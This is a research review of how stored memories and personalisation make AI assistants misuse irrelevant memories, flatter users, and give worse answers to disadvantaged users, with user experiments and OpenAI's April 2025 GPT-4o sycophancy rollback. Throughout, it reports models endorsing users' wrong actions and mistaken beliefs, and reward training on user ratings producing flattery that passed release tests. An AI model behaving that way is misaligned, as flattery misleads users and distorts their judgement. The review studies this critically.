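Suppose an assistant has stored three facts about a mother. She is a keen birdwatcher, she works two cleaning jobs, and she believes that sugar makes children hyperactive. She asks why her son couldn't settle after a birthday party.

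If the assistant compares him to a flock of starlings, it has used a memory that is irrelevant to her question. If it blames the cake, it has endorsed a belief that she didn't mention in her question and that controlled trials don't support. If it gives her two vague sentences about stress at home, but gives a company director a careful answer about noise, excitement and a late bedtime, it has given her a worse answer.

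Ignoring every memory wouldn't solve the problem. If the assistant also knew that the boy took a medicine that can disturb sleep, it should mention the medicine.

### Using memories where they are irrelevant

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 questions that didn't require the stored memories, which came from other parts of the user's life. An LLM judge decided whether the memories had distorted the reply. The median failure rate was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

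The researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these figures don't estimate how often the fault occurs in ordinary use. They also counted a question as failed if any of three replies was bad. Under this rule, a model whose replies failed independently 22% of the time would fail 53% of the questions. When the researchers swapped memories at random between questions, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. An irrelevant memory is therefore most likely to appear in a reply when something in the question resembles it.

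*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 questions built around the long conversation histories of 20 people. It tests for sycophancy, repetition and irrelevant use of memories, which the paper calls forms of over-personalisation. Adding memory lowered models' overall scores by 26% to 61%. On questions unrelated to anything in the user's history, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, as expected, since it had no memories to bring up. Comparing different memory systems is therefore more informative.

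| GPT-4o-mini with | Avoids irrelevant memories | Recalls past conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple retrieval | 78 | 49 |
| Mem0 | 48 | 6 |
| MemU | 38 | 57 |
| MEMOS | 43 | 78 |

MEMOS had the best recall but often used memories where they didn't belong. Mem0 did badly on both tests, so good recall alone doesn't explain overuse. Hu and colleagues found that the systems retrieved memories even when no stored memory was relevant. The models also gave each word of the memories more than twice as much attention (an internal weighting of the input) as each word of the question. This fits the explanation that memories crowd out the request, although attention is an imperfect guide to what influences a reply.

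Memory also made GPT-4o-mini's answers to different questions about the same interest more alike, lowering its variety score from 72 to between 54 and 63. A birdwatcher who asks for several weekend plans might get a nature reserve every time, even if each suggestion is reasonable on its own.

### Agreeing with someone the model remembers

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students at American colleges spent two weeks asking everyday questions of a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini, averaging 90 each. The researchers then gave five models these conversations, or memory profiles extracted from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An LLM judge counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done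 anything wrong.

| | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Some of the increase did not depend on information about the user, since conversations with no personal details still raised the rate by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the information itself. The results for Llama are less reliable because the researchers excluded the 38% of real conversation histories for which it produced gibberish.

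Jain and colleagues also asked participants how closely the model's explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Adding the conversation history made no significant difference on average, and brought explanations closer to a participant's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. Learning more about users can therefore make a model more likely to mirror their politics, but a long prompt or an instruction to personalise may be enough to make it side with them more generally.

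Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found similar differences in ChatGPT itself. They gave it four statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, DEI programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. More of the answers to "Republican" users mentioned the economy and local matters, while more of those to "Democratic" users mentioned democracy and global matters. Custom instructions and memory had similar effects. The answers for a user with no stated views most resembled those for the Democratic user with custom instructions.

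This study used the real memory feature, which Jain and colleagues couldn't access through the developer interface. But it had only one memory account for each political side and relied mainly on a qualitative reading, so some of the differences could be random. A different emphasis also isn't necessarily an error. An answer that starts from a user's priorities may help her if she asks which policies to support, but it is more worrying if she asks for a neutral explanation and doesn't know that her earlier remarks have shaped it.

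### How a summary can lose the correction

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested why a short profile would increase agreement more than the full conversation. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science or medicine, or a moral view that would justify a wrong act. They later asked the model a related multiple-choice question, giving it either the full conversation or the statements that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one the user's belief supported.

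| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 memories | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS memories | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep memories | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The model and the original conversation were the same in every row, so the increase comes from how the memory systems condensed and presented the conversation. In further tests, changing either the memory text or the prompt around it raised sycophancy. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, which can keep the user's claim but drop the assistant's objection. In the birthday example, the assistant may have explained last month that trials found no effect of sugar. If the system stored only "believes sugar makes children hyperactive", the assistant won't see that explanation when the mother asks about the party.

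Their comparison of different conversations supports this account. When the assistant had challenged the user's moral view instead of supporting it, the later rate of sycophancy fell from 25% to 16% with Zep but only from 44% to 42% with Mem0. When the user had accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 7%. Memories of correct beliefs turned between 72% and 87% of the models' wrong answers to moral questions into right ones. The models therefore seem to follow the user's beliefs as recorded in memory, whether or not those beliefs are right.

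The large effect on moral questions doesn't just reflect reasonable disagreement, because the questions had only two options and their source had excluded controversial cases. But a user who states a moral principle may expect later advice to respect it, and a multiple-choice question can't show whether the model would have explained its doubts. For factual questions, the much smaller effect on science is the better guide to GPT-5.2's behavior.

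Stored memories reduce factual accuracy more in other models. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once said her school taught her that the Great Wall is visible from space, and who later asks whether it is. On such questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory and 56% to 63% of the time with it, depending on which of seven memory systems it used.

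Better retrieval alone wouldn't fix this. When Xiang and colleagues tested memory systems with the small model Qwen3-8B, 61–62% of the errors in three of the systems came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. In one task, a remembered preference conflicted with verified evidence, such as a favourite laptop with worse specifications than another. The memory system A-Mem retrieved both the preference and the evidence every time, but Qwen3-8B answered correctly in only 26% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly in 83% with the same memory system, so accuracy depends heavily on how well the model weighs the information it receives.

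*PersistBench* reports much higher rates of sycophancy. The median across models was 98%, and the lowest rate was 59%, for GPT-5.2. The sycophancy questions went through the same search for failures as the questions on irrelevant memories, so the rates mainly show that such failures are easy to find. GPT-5.1's stability in Jain and colleagues' test doesn't show that OpenAI's models are immune, given GPT-5.2's results on the moral questions.

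### Worse answers for some users

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the user's social position affects how well a model understands emotions. They wrote two versions of each of 30 profiles. In one pair, the advantaged user holds a prestigious chair in history at an Ivy League university, and the disadvantaged one teaches at three community colleges and sells blood plasma to pay for research materials. Each of 15 models then answered questions from a standard test of emotional understanding, which were about people other than the user. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the correct answer is joy. The paper's illustration shows a model choosing pride when the user is advantaged and relief when the user is disadvantaged.

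Since the questions concern a third person, the user's circumstances shouldn't change the answers. The researchers asked annotators to check this and removed nine of the 42 questions because their answers might reasonably depend on who was asking. Profiles significantly changed accuracy in 11 of the 15 models, usually lowering it. The table shows some of the results.

| Correct answers | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
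|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Six models answered significantly more accurately for advantaged users, while Qwen2.5 7B was significantly more accurate for disadvantaged ones. The gaps are small. Each of the 33 questions is worth about 3 percentage points, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap is less than one question and DeepSeek-R1's is less than two. The differences are statistically significant across the profiles tested, but a different set of questions might produce different gaps.

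Adding any profile often made a larger difference than changing the user's status. Some of the loss from adding a profile may come from the extra text, because unrelated conversations placed before the questions reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 69% to 44%. Extra text is a less likely explanation for the gap between the two kinds of user, since both had profiles and the researchers found little sign that length, readability or sentiment caused it.

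It is also unclear which part of a profile matters. Fang and colleagues found no significant differences when they varied only income, education or disability in three models, but two of those models had also shown no significant gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users in the main test. The effects of gender, religion and age varied in direction. For example, when giving emotional advice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower with women than with men, while Qwen3 4B in its reasoning mode scored higher with women.

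Irrelevant facts about a user can reduce the quality of an answer, and in several models from 2024 and 2025 the loss was somewhat greater for disadvantaged users. The evidence does not show that memory always favours the privileged. The mother in the example might not notice the difference in quality in any one reply, but it could add up over many conversations.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to show the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried two ways of selecting them. The first kept only memories whose similarity in meaning to the question scored above a threshold. The second had a separate language model choose. The table shows average failure rates, including how often the assistant failed to make full use of a memory that would have helped.

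| Memories supplied | Irrelevant use | Sycophancy | Helpful memory missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 50% | 88% | about 20% |
| Those a language model selected | 31% | almost unchanged | 27% |
| Those with a similarity score of at least 60% | 0% | 14% | 97% |

The strict similarity rule removed nearly all personalisation. The language model selected memories more usefully but did little to reduce sycophancy, probably because a mistaken belief is often relevant to the question. For the mother's request, a good filter would remove the memory about birdwatching and keep her belief about sugar, which is the memory most likely to mislead the model.

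Instructions involve a similar trade-off. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. When it had the full conversation history, its accuracy on conflicts between memory and evidence rose by about 32 points. But it became 13 to 21 points worse at using valid preferences in every setup they tested. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy in all four setups. Hu and colleagues tested five ways of checking or condensing memories after retrieval. The most effective raised scores on their benchmark by up to 20% but lowered recall of past conversations by up to 8.5%. Those that preserved recall raised scores by at most 6.7%.

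Pulipaka and colleagues used an optimisation program to generate guidelines from examples of failure. The guidelines told models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's beliefs as fact. They gave a better balance between using helpful memories and avoiding misuse than the less specific instruction to ignore memories by default. Without such guidelines, Claude Opus 4.5 missed only 2% of helpful memories and used irrelevant ones in 18% of cases, but it failed 88% of the sycophancy questions. GPT-4o used irrelevant memories in only 13% of cases, but it missed 53% of the helpful ones.

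Bensal and colleagues had the memory system also store the assistant's side of the conversation, or a summary of the whole exchange. They report that this substantially reduced sycophancy, while recall of facts stayed as good or improved. The approach suits the birthday example because the note could record both the mother's belief and the evidence against it, but it can't help when nobody has yet challenged the belief.

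These remedies target irrelevance and agreement, but a system that improves on both could still serve some users worse than others. Fang and colleagues compared using a full user profile with using only the three most relevant sentences, retrieved by a search program. For Llama 4 Maverick, retrieval reduced the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users from 6.7 points to 3.7. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was 4.8 points with the full profile and 4.0 with retrieval.

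They also tried changing the weights, using DPO to train two small models on about 500 preference pairs in which the better reply ignored an irrelevant profile. The gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users fell from 1.7 points to 0.4 in Qwen3 1.7B. In Gemma 2 2B it reversed, from 5.5 points in favour of advantaged users to 2.3 in favour of disadvantaged ones. Both models became more accurate on the emotional test, but their instruction-following scores fell by 2 and 4 points. Preference training can evidently teach a model to ignore a profile, but these models may also have learned to ignore some of what users asked for.

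## Experiments with people: what users prefer and what it does to them

Audits can't show whether users end up better or worse off. Many experiments with people can't either, because they measure only how much participants liked the replies. Three studies from 2026 also measured outcomes such as willingness to apologise after a quarrel or satisfaction with friends. A fourth tested which kinds of personalisation people like.

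### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim. A model can flatter a user while contradicting him, as when he writes "I think I did something wrong" and it replies "You did what's right for you". The paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026, but the 11 models it covers, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier.

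An LLM judge sorted the replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice. Among the replies that openly approved or disapproved of the user's action, 39% of those from human advisers (newspaper columnists and people who wrote top-voted Reddit comments) approved. For the models, the average was 87%, with a range of 77% to 94%.

The paper's abstract reports that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The counts in the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), show that the gap on these requests is 48 percentage points and that the models' rate was 2.2 times the human one. If the models' rate had been 1.49 times the human one, it would have been only 58%. The 49 in the abstract matches the average gap in percentage points across the paper's three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47).

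Both the gap and the ratio leave out replies that took no open position, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. When those replies are included, the preprint's counts show that the models endorsed users in 25% of replies on average, and people did in 12%. The models still endorsed users about twice as often, but the gap falls to 13 points. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, endorsed users about as rarely as people did. Open disapproval appeared in 19% of human replies and about 3% of the models'.

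The second set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, so the human rate of clearing posters is 0% by design. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. Random guessing would have cleared 50%, so this result can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement. To distinguish them, one would also need to know how often the same models wrongly blame posters whom the forum had cleared.

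The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Again counting only open verdicts, models endorsed 47% of these acts on average, from 22% for Qwen2.5-7B to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. There is no human rate for comparison.

Reddit is a questionable standard for advice because voters there are strangers with no friendship to protect, and they may reward bluntness. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum has its own norms, and report that the results held when they used judgements from online crowd-workers instead. This makes it less likely that Reddit users are unusually harsh, but crowd-workers are strangers too. Neither group's judgements show how often friends or relatives would take someone's side, which a person would need to know when deciding whether to ask them or a chatbot.

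### Talking through a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute, such as a man whose news of his wife's pregnancy upset a sister-in-law who had just miscarried. They read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

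The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on a 7-point scale after an agreeing reply than after a disapproving one.

| | Imagined dispute, reply's tone varied | Imagined dispute, reply's source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In relative terms, people who discussed a real conflict with the agreeing chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the quality of its replies 9% higher, trusted it 8–9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. A developer choosing between the two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the agreeing one.

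A friendly, informal tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Training for warmth can increase agreement, as described earlier, but in this experiment the harm came from the agreement itself. Participants trusted the reply less when they were told an AI had written it than when they thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

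The agreeing chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the disapproving one raised it much more often. This difference may explain part of the effect, but the researchers didn't vary it separately.

An important weakness of the comparison is that no group talked to a neutral assistant, so the one-point gap in the live study could arise because agreement made people more self-righteous, disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because they had found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval. It is also unsurprising that people preferred a chatbot that defended them to one that called their conduct morally unacceptable.

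We also can't tell from the live study who was right. According to the preprint, the researchers chose fairly minor conflicts in which either side could have a good case, such as leaving a sibling off a party guest list. Some participants probably had nothing to apologise for, and the disapproving chatbot blamed them anyway. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgement because the crowd had found the person at fault. However, participants had no real relationship at stake in those disputes.

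### Would they have apologised?

Nobody checked whether the participants later made amends. The closest measure of behaviour is from the imagined disputes, where participants wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. Writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but the messages were never sent. The instructions also asked participants to explain why they were "in the right or in the wrong", shortly after they had read a verdict on that question.

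In a real quarrel, people have time to cool down, the other person may get in touch, and a friend may disagree with the chatbot. The effect on conduct could therefore be smaller than the effect on intentions, but it could also be larger for someone who consults the chatbot throughout the quarrel.

The agreeing chatbot in the experiment was probably not much more agreeable than a commercial one. When the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the same conversations, both endorsed the user's actions about as often as the agreeing chatbot did. But the conversations already contained replies from an experimental chatbot, which may have influenced how the two models responded.

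### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States. All the chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one agreed with and supported the user's views. For the neutral one, a second pass through the model removed validating language from each reply. Some studies also included a challenging chatbot that pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

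In the longest study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of these three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it 12 times over three weeks. The chatbots did not remember earlier conversations. The suggested topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the chatbot's agreement was riskier than in many ordinary conversations.

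People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. They found no significant difference in the time people spent with others.

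The sycophantic group still preferred friends and family to the chatbot for personal advice, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The sycophantic group also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. In the researchers' statistical model, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. That analysis relies on correlations between people's answers, so it can't show that feeling understood by a chatbot made friends seem worse.

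The sycophantic and neutral groups felt about equally well understood by other people, scored about the same on intellectual humility, and had similar emotional well-being. The sycophantic group also didn't rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person than the neutral group did. Both groups used a chatbot, so these comparisons don't show whether either would have done better without one.

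In another of the studies, with 592 people, a single conversation had similarly small effects. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, participants expected to need more effort to make a chosen friend, relative or partner understand the same problem (0.18 standard deviations) and were more inclined to feel they had already discussed it enough (0.26). If they then don't talk to that person, they miss the chance to hear a different view.

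In the final study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without being told which was which, and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

This preference is moderate, but reward training could amplify it, as in the earlier examples. The paper's test statistic implies that the other two chatbots split the remaining choices fairly evenly. If a model started out using all three styles equally often, idealised training on these choices at an optimisation pressure of 5 would make it use the sycophantic style about 97% of the time.

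### Five days with an assistant that knows the user

In those experiments, the chatbots' only information about users came from the current conversation. Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in personalised assistants, tested what happens when an assistant has more. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days.

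The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions. One had summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's life and personality, and the third had no personal information. Participants rated both personalised versions as clearly more tailored to them than the third.

Most changes during the week were similar in all three groups. The table's middle column shows the average daily rise in the group without personalisation.

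| | Rise per day | Difference made by personalisation |
|---|---:|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 | None detected |
| Perceived competence | 0.14 | None detected |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.14 | None detected |
| Depth of conversation, self-reported | 0.11 | None detected |
| Pieces of personal information shared, counted from transcripts | 0.16 | A further 0.10 per day with memory |
| Willingness to take the advice | 0.08 | Lower on the first day with either kind |

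Akbulut and colleagues attribute these shared changes to repeated exposure. Exposure probably does explain the changes in closeness and perceived usefulness, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show what five days of questionnaires and thinking about relationships would do on their own. The analysis also includes only people who completed all five sessions. About 10% dropped out after the first, and they may have liked the chatbot less.

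The disclosure results show why it helps to measure behaviour as well as self-reports. Participants with the memory-based chatbot didn't describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate than the others did, but the transcripts show that the amount of personal information they shared grew faster. Their average over the week was 3.3 pieces, compared with 3.0 without personalisation, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Users may therefore tell an assistant with a memory more about themselves without noticing. The researchers didn't correct the disclosure counts for the number of outcomes they tested, so another trial should confirm this result before anyone relies on it.

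Personalisation initially made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. This can't explain the result for the memory-based version, which had no memories on the first day. But that version had the same personalisation instructions, which the researchers acknowledge in a footnote may be responsible. Jain and colleagues likewise suspected that an instruction to personalise mattered more than the information itself. In the group with a questionnaire-based profile, the difference had roughly halved by the fifth day.

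Participants also became more accepting of seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots, and of sharing intimate information with them. Acceptance of seeking advice rose slightly less in both personalised groups. At the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. The paper reports that comfort with asking people fell over the week, except in the group with a questionnaire-based profile, where comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The difference between this group and the group without personalisation was statistically significant only for experts.

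The researchers think this is because a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. They didn't test that explanation, and users didn't feel any less close to the chatbot with the questionnaire.

Personalisation had no detectable effect on several other outcomes that critics worry about. Participants with a personalised chatbot were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a task with money apparently at stake, although an exploratory analysis found that the memory-based group accepted plausible suggestions more often. There were no statistically significant differences in regret about sharing information or in how creepy the chatbot seemed, although according to a figure caption in the paper, questionnaire-based profiles may increase regret and memory makes the chatbot seem less creepy.

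These null results rule out large effects better than small ones. The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, but recruited fewer people than they had intended. The trial could have missed effects as small as those in the three-week study of sycophancy. After a pilot, the researchers told all the chatbots not to heighten the emotional tone of a conversation, so a product without that instruction might have had stronger effects.

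### Which kind of personalisation people prefer

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer a model trained on their own past choices. For a dataset called PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbots' replies to their own prompts in 2023. Two years later, 530 of them returned to talk to four models side by side, without knowing which was which.

One was an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Another used a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt, based either on demographic details or on a fuller summary that GPT-4o had written. For the third, the researchers trained Llama with DPO on everyone's ratings together. The fourth learned from the same ratings but also had a representation of each individual, a short series of numerical vectors placed before the prompt:

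$$e_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}V_k.$$

All users share the building blocks $V_k$, and each user $u$ has personal weights $w_{u,k}$. Training minimises $\alpha L_u+(1-\alpha)L_0$, where $L_u$ is the DPO loss with the user's own representation and $L_0$ is the loss with a generic one. The $L_0$ term trains the model to serve people it has no data on.

Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the ordinary one and to the one with a description in its prompt. This doesn't show that personalising the weights works better than personalising the prompt, because the prompted model had not been trained on the PRISM ratings and so lacked whatever the other two had learned about what people in general like. Comparing the two fine-tuned models is a fairer test of individual tailoring, and the gain there was marginal. Possible reasons are that each person had supplied only about 46 ratings on average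 and that tastes can change in two years.

Fine-tuning on the ratings also made the models more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. This directly demonstrates a risk that theory predicts, because the ratings came from real people who later preferred the resulting models. It also fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who judge replies to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do. To test this, researchers would need to train a second model on independent raters' judgements of the same replies.

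When asked about personalisation in general, participants preferred saying what they want to having it inferred from their demographics or chat history. Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real users did, but they predicted individual choices poorly and raised different topics. Such simulations could help a developer choose between models, but they would be a poor guide to what a particular person wants.

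### When liking and later outcomes diverge

The experiments consistently show that people like being agreed with, but their results differ on how much harm it does. In the *Science* experiments, a single reply or conversation changed how people saw their part in a conflict. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking to a neutral one.

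The choice of comparison probably explains much of this. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, which should produce a larger gap than comparing it with neutrality. The studies also measured different outcomes, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more. Replacing a typical assistant with a neutral one would therefore probably have a smaller effect than the one reported in *Science*. Replacing it with one that points out the user's mistakes might have a larger effect, but that assistant would criticize some users unfairly.

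The studies also differ on what turns people away from human advice. In the three-week study, the chatbot's agreement with users was the cause, since both groups talked to a chatbot equally often. In the five-day trial, participants became less comfortable asking people even when the chatbot had not been instructed to be sycophantic. Ordinary models tend to agree with users, so sycophancy could still have contributed. A trial could separate these explanations by varying both agreement and memory, and by including people who used no chatbot but answered the same questions.

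None of the studies measured whether the advice led to good outcomes. Being less willing to apologise is good for someone leaving an abusive partner but bad for someone who has insulted a friend. Asking both people about the quarrel a month later would be a better test of the advice than any rating at the end of a chat.

Developers might reward agreement less if they asked users which reply was more objective instead of which chatbot they wanted to continue with. In Ibrahim and colleagues' final study, people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice than people who chose the sycophantic one. Changing the question wouldn't solve the problem completely, because many people can't tell when a chatbot is flattering them. When participants in the live and imagined disputes wrote down their impressions, 7% of those who had received agreement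 spontaneously called the AI objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had received criticism.

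## Deployed assistants: the GPT-4o update and the usage records

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on some of its users, saw that they seemed to like it and released it to everyone. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts of the GPT-4o update, describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Staff develop and test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model. Reinforcement learning uses several rewards at once, and their relative weights affect how the finished model behaves.

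The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

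OpenAI did not publish the weights or say exactly what the primary reward measured. An invented example shows how changes that seem acceptable separately could cause problems together. Suppose the reward scores a correction 0.4 points higher than an agreeing reply, and each of three changes to the reward reduces that gap by 0.2 points. If the base policy agrees 40% of the time and the optimisation pressure is 5, the trained model agrees 8% of the time with none of the changes, 20% with any one, 40% with two and 64% with all three. A developer who tested each change separately would see no rate above 20%.

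OpenAI did test the combined model before release, with mixed results.

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it seemed slightly off |

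OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not track sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned that work into release tests. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Expert testers did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

The user trial was also a poor check on the new reward, because both used thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn approval should do well in a trial that measures approval, whether it has learned to give better answers or to flatter people. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

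The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, invite volunteers to try some models early and publish the known limitations of each update. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. That would help people who dislike flattery, but people who want a chatbot to agree with them could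 use the same settings to get more flattery.

### What outsiders could check

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Examples like this show that the sycophancy was real and potentially dangerous, but not how common it was, because people share the most striking replies and OpenAI's two posts give no rate of sycophancy before or after the update.

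Outsiders had less evidence about the cause. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions a change in the system prompt that "may have caused this", whereas OpenAI mainly blamed the training. OpenAI's emergency change to the prompt doesn't show which explanation is right, because a new instruction can either suppress a habit the model learned in training or replace an old instruction that was encouraging it.

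The excessive agreement was obvious, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the training had rewarded. Willison (2025), a software developer, criticised OpenAI's first post as "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

Engineers can often confirm the cause of an outage by removing the suspected fault and leaving everything else in place. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports an equivalent test, such as retraining the model without the thumbs reward. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them mattered. There may not even be a single cause. In the invented example, removing any one of the three changes cuts the rate of agreement from 64% to 40%, so each counts equally as a cause.

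In its first post, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, but in the second, which it called an "early assessment", it listed the thumbs reward as one of several changes that may have contributed to the sycophancy. Training experiments make it plausible that the thumbs reward contributed. Williams and colleagues produced harmful agreement by training on simulated approval, and Kirk and colleagues found more sycophancy after training on real users' ratings. Neither experiment can establish how much the thumbs reward contributed in this update.

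### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Usage records can supply the rates missing from OpenAI's account. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The paper later appeared as a poster at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

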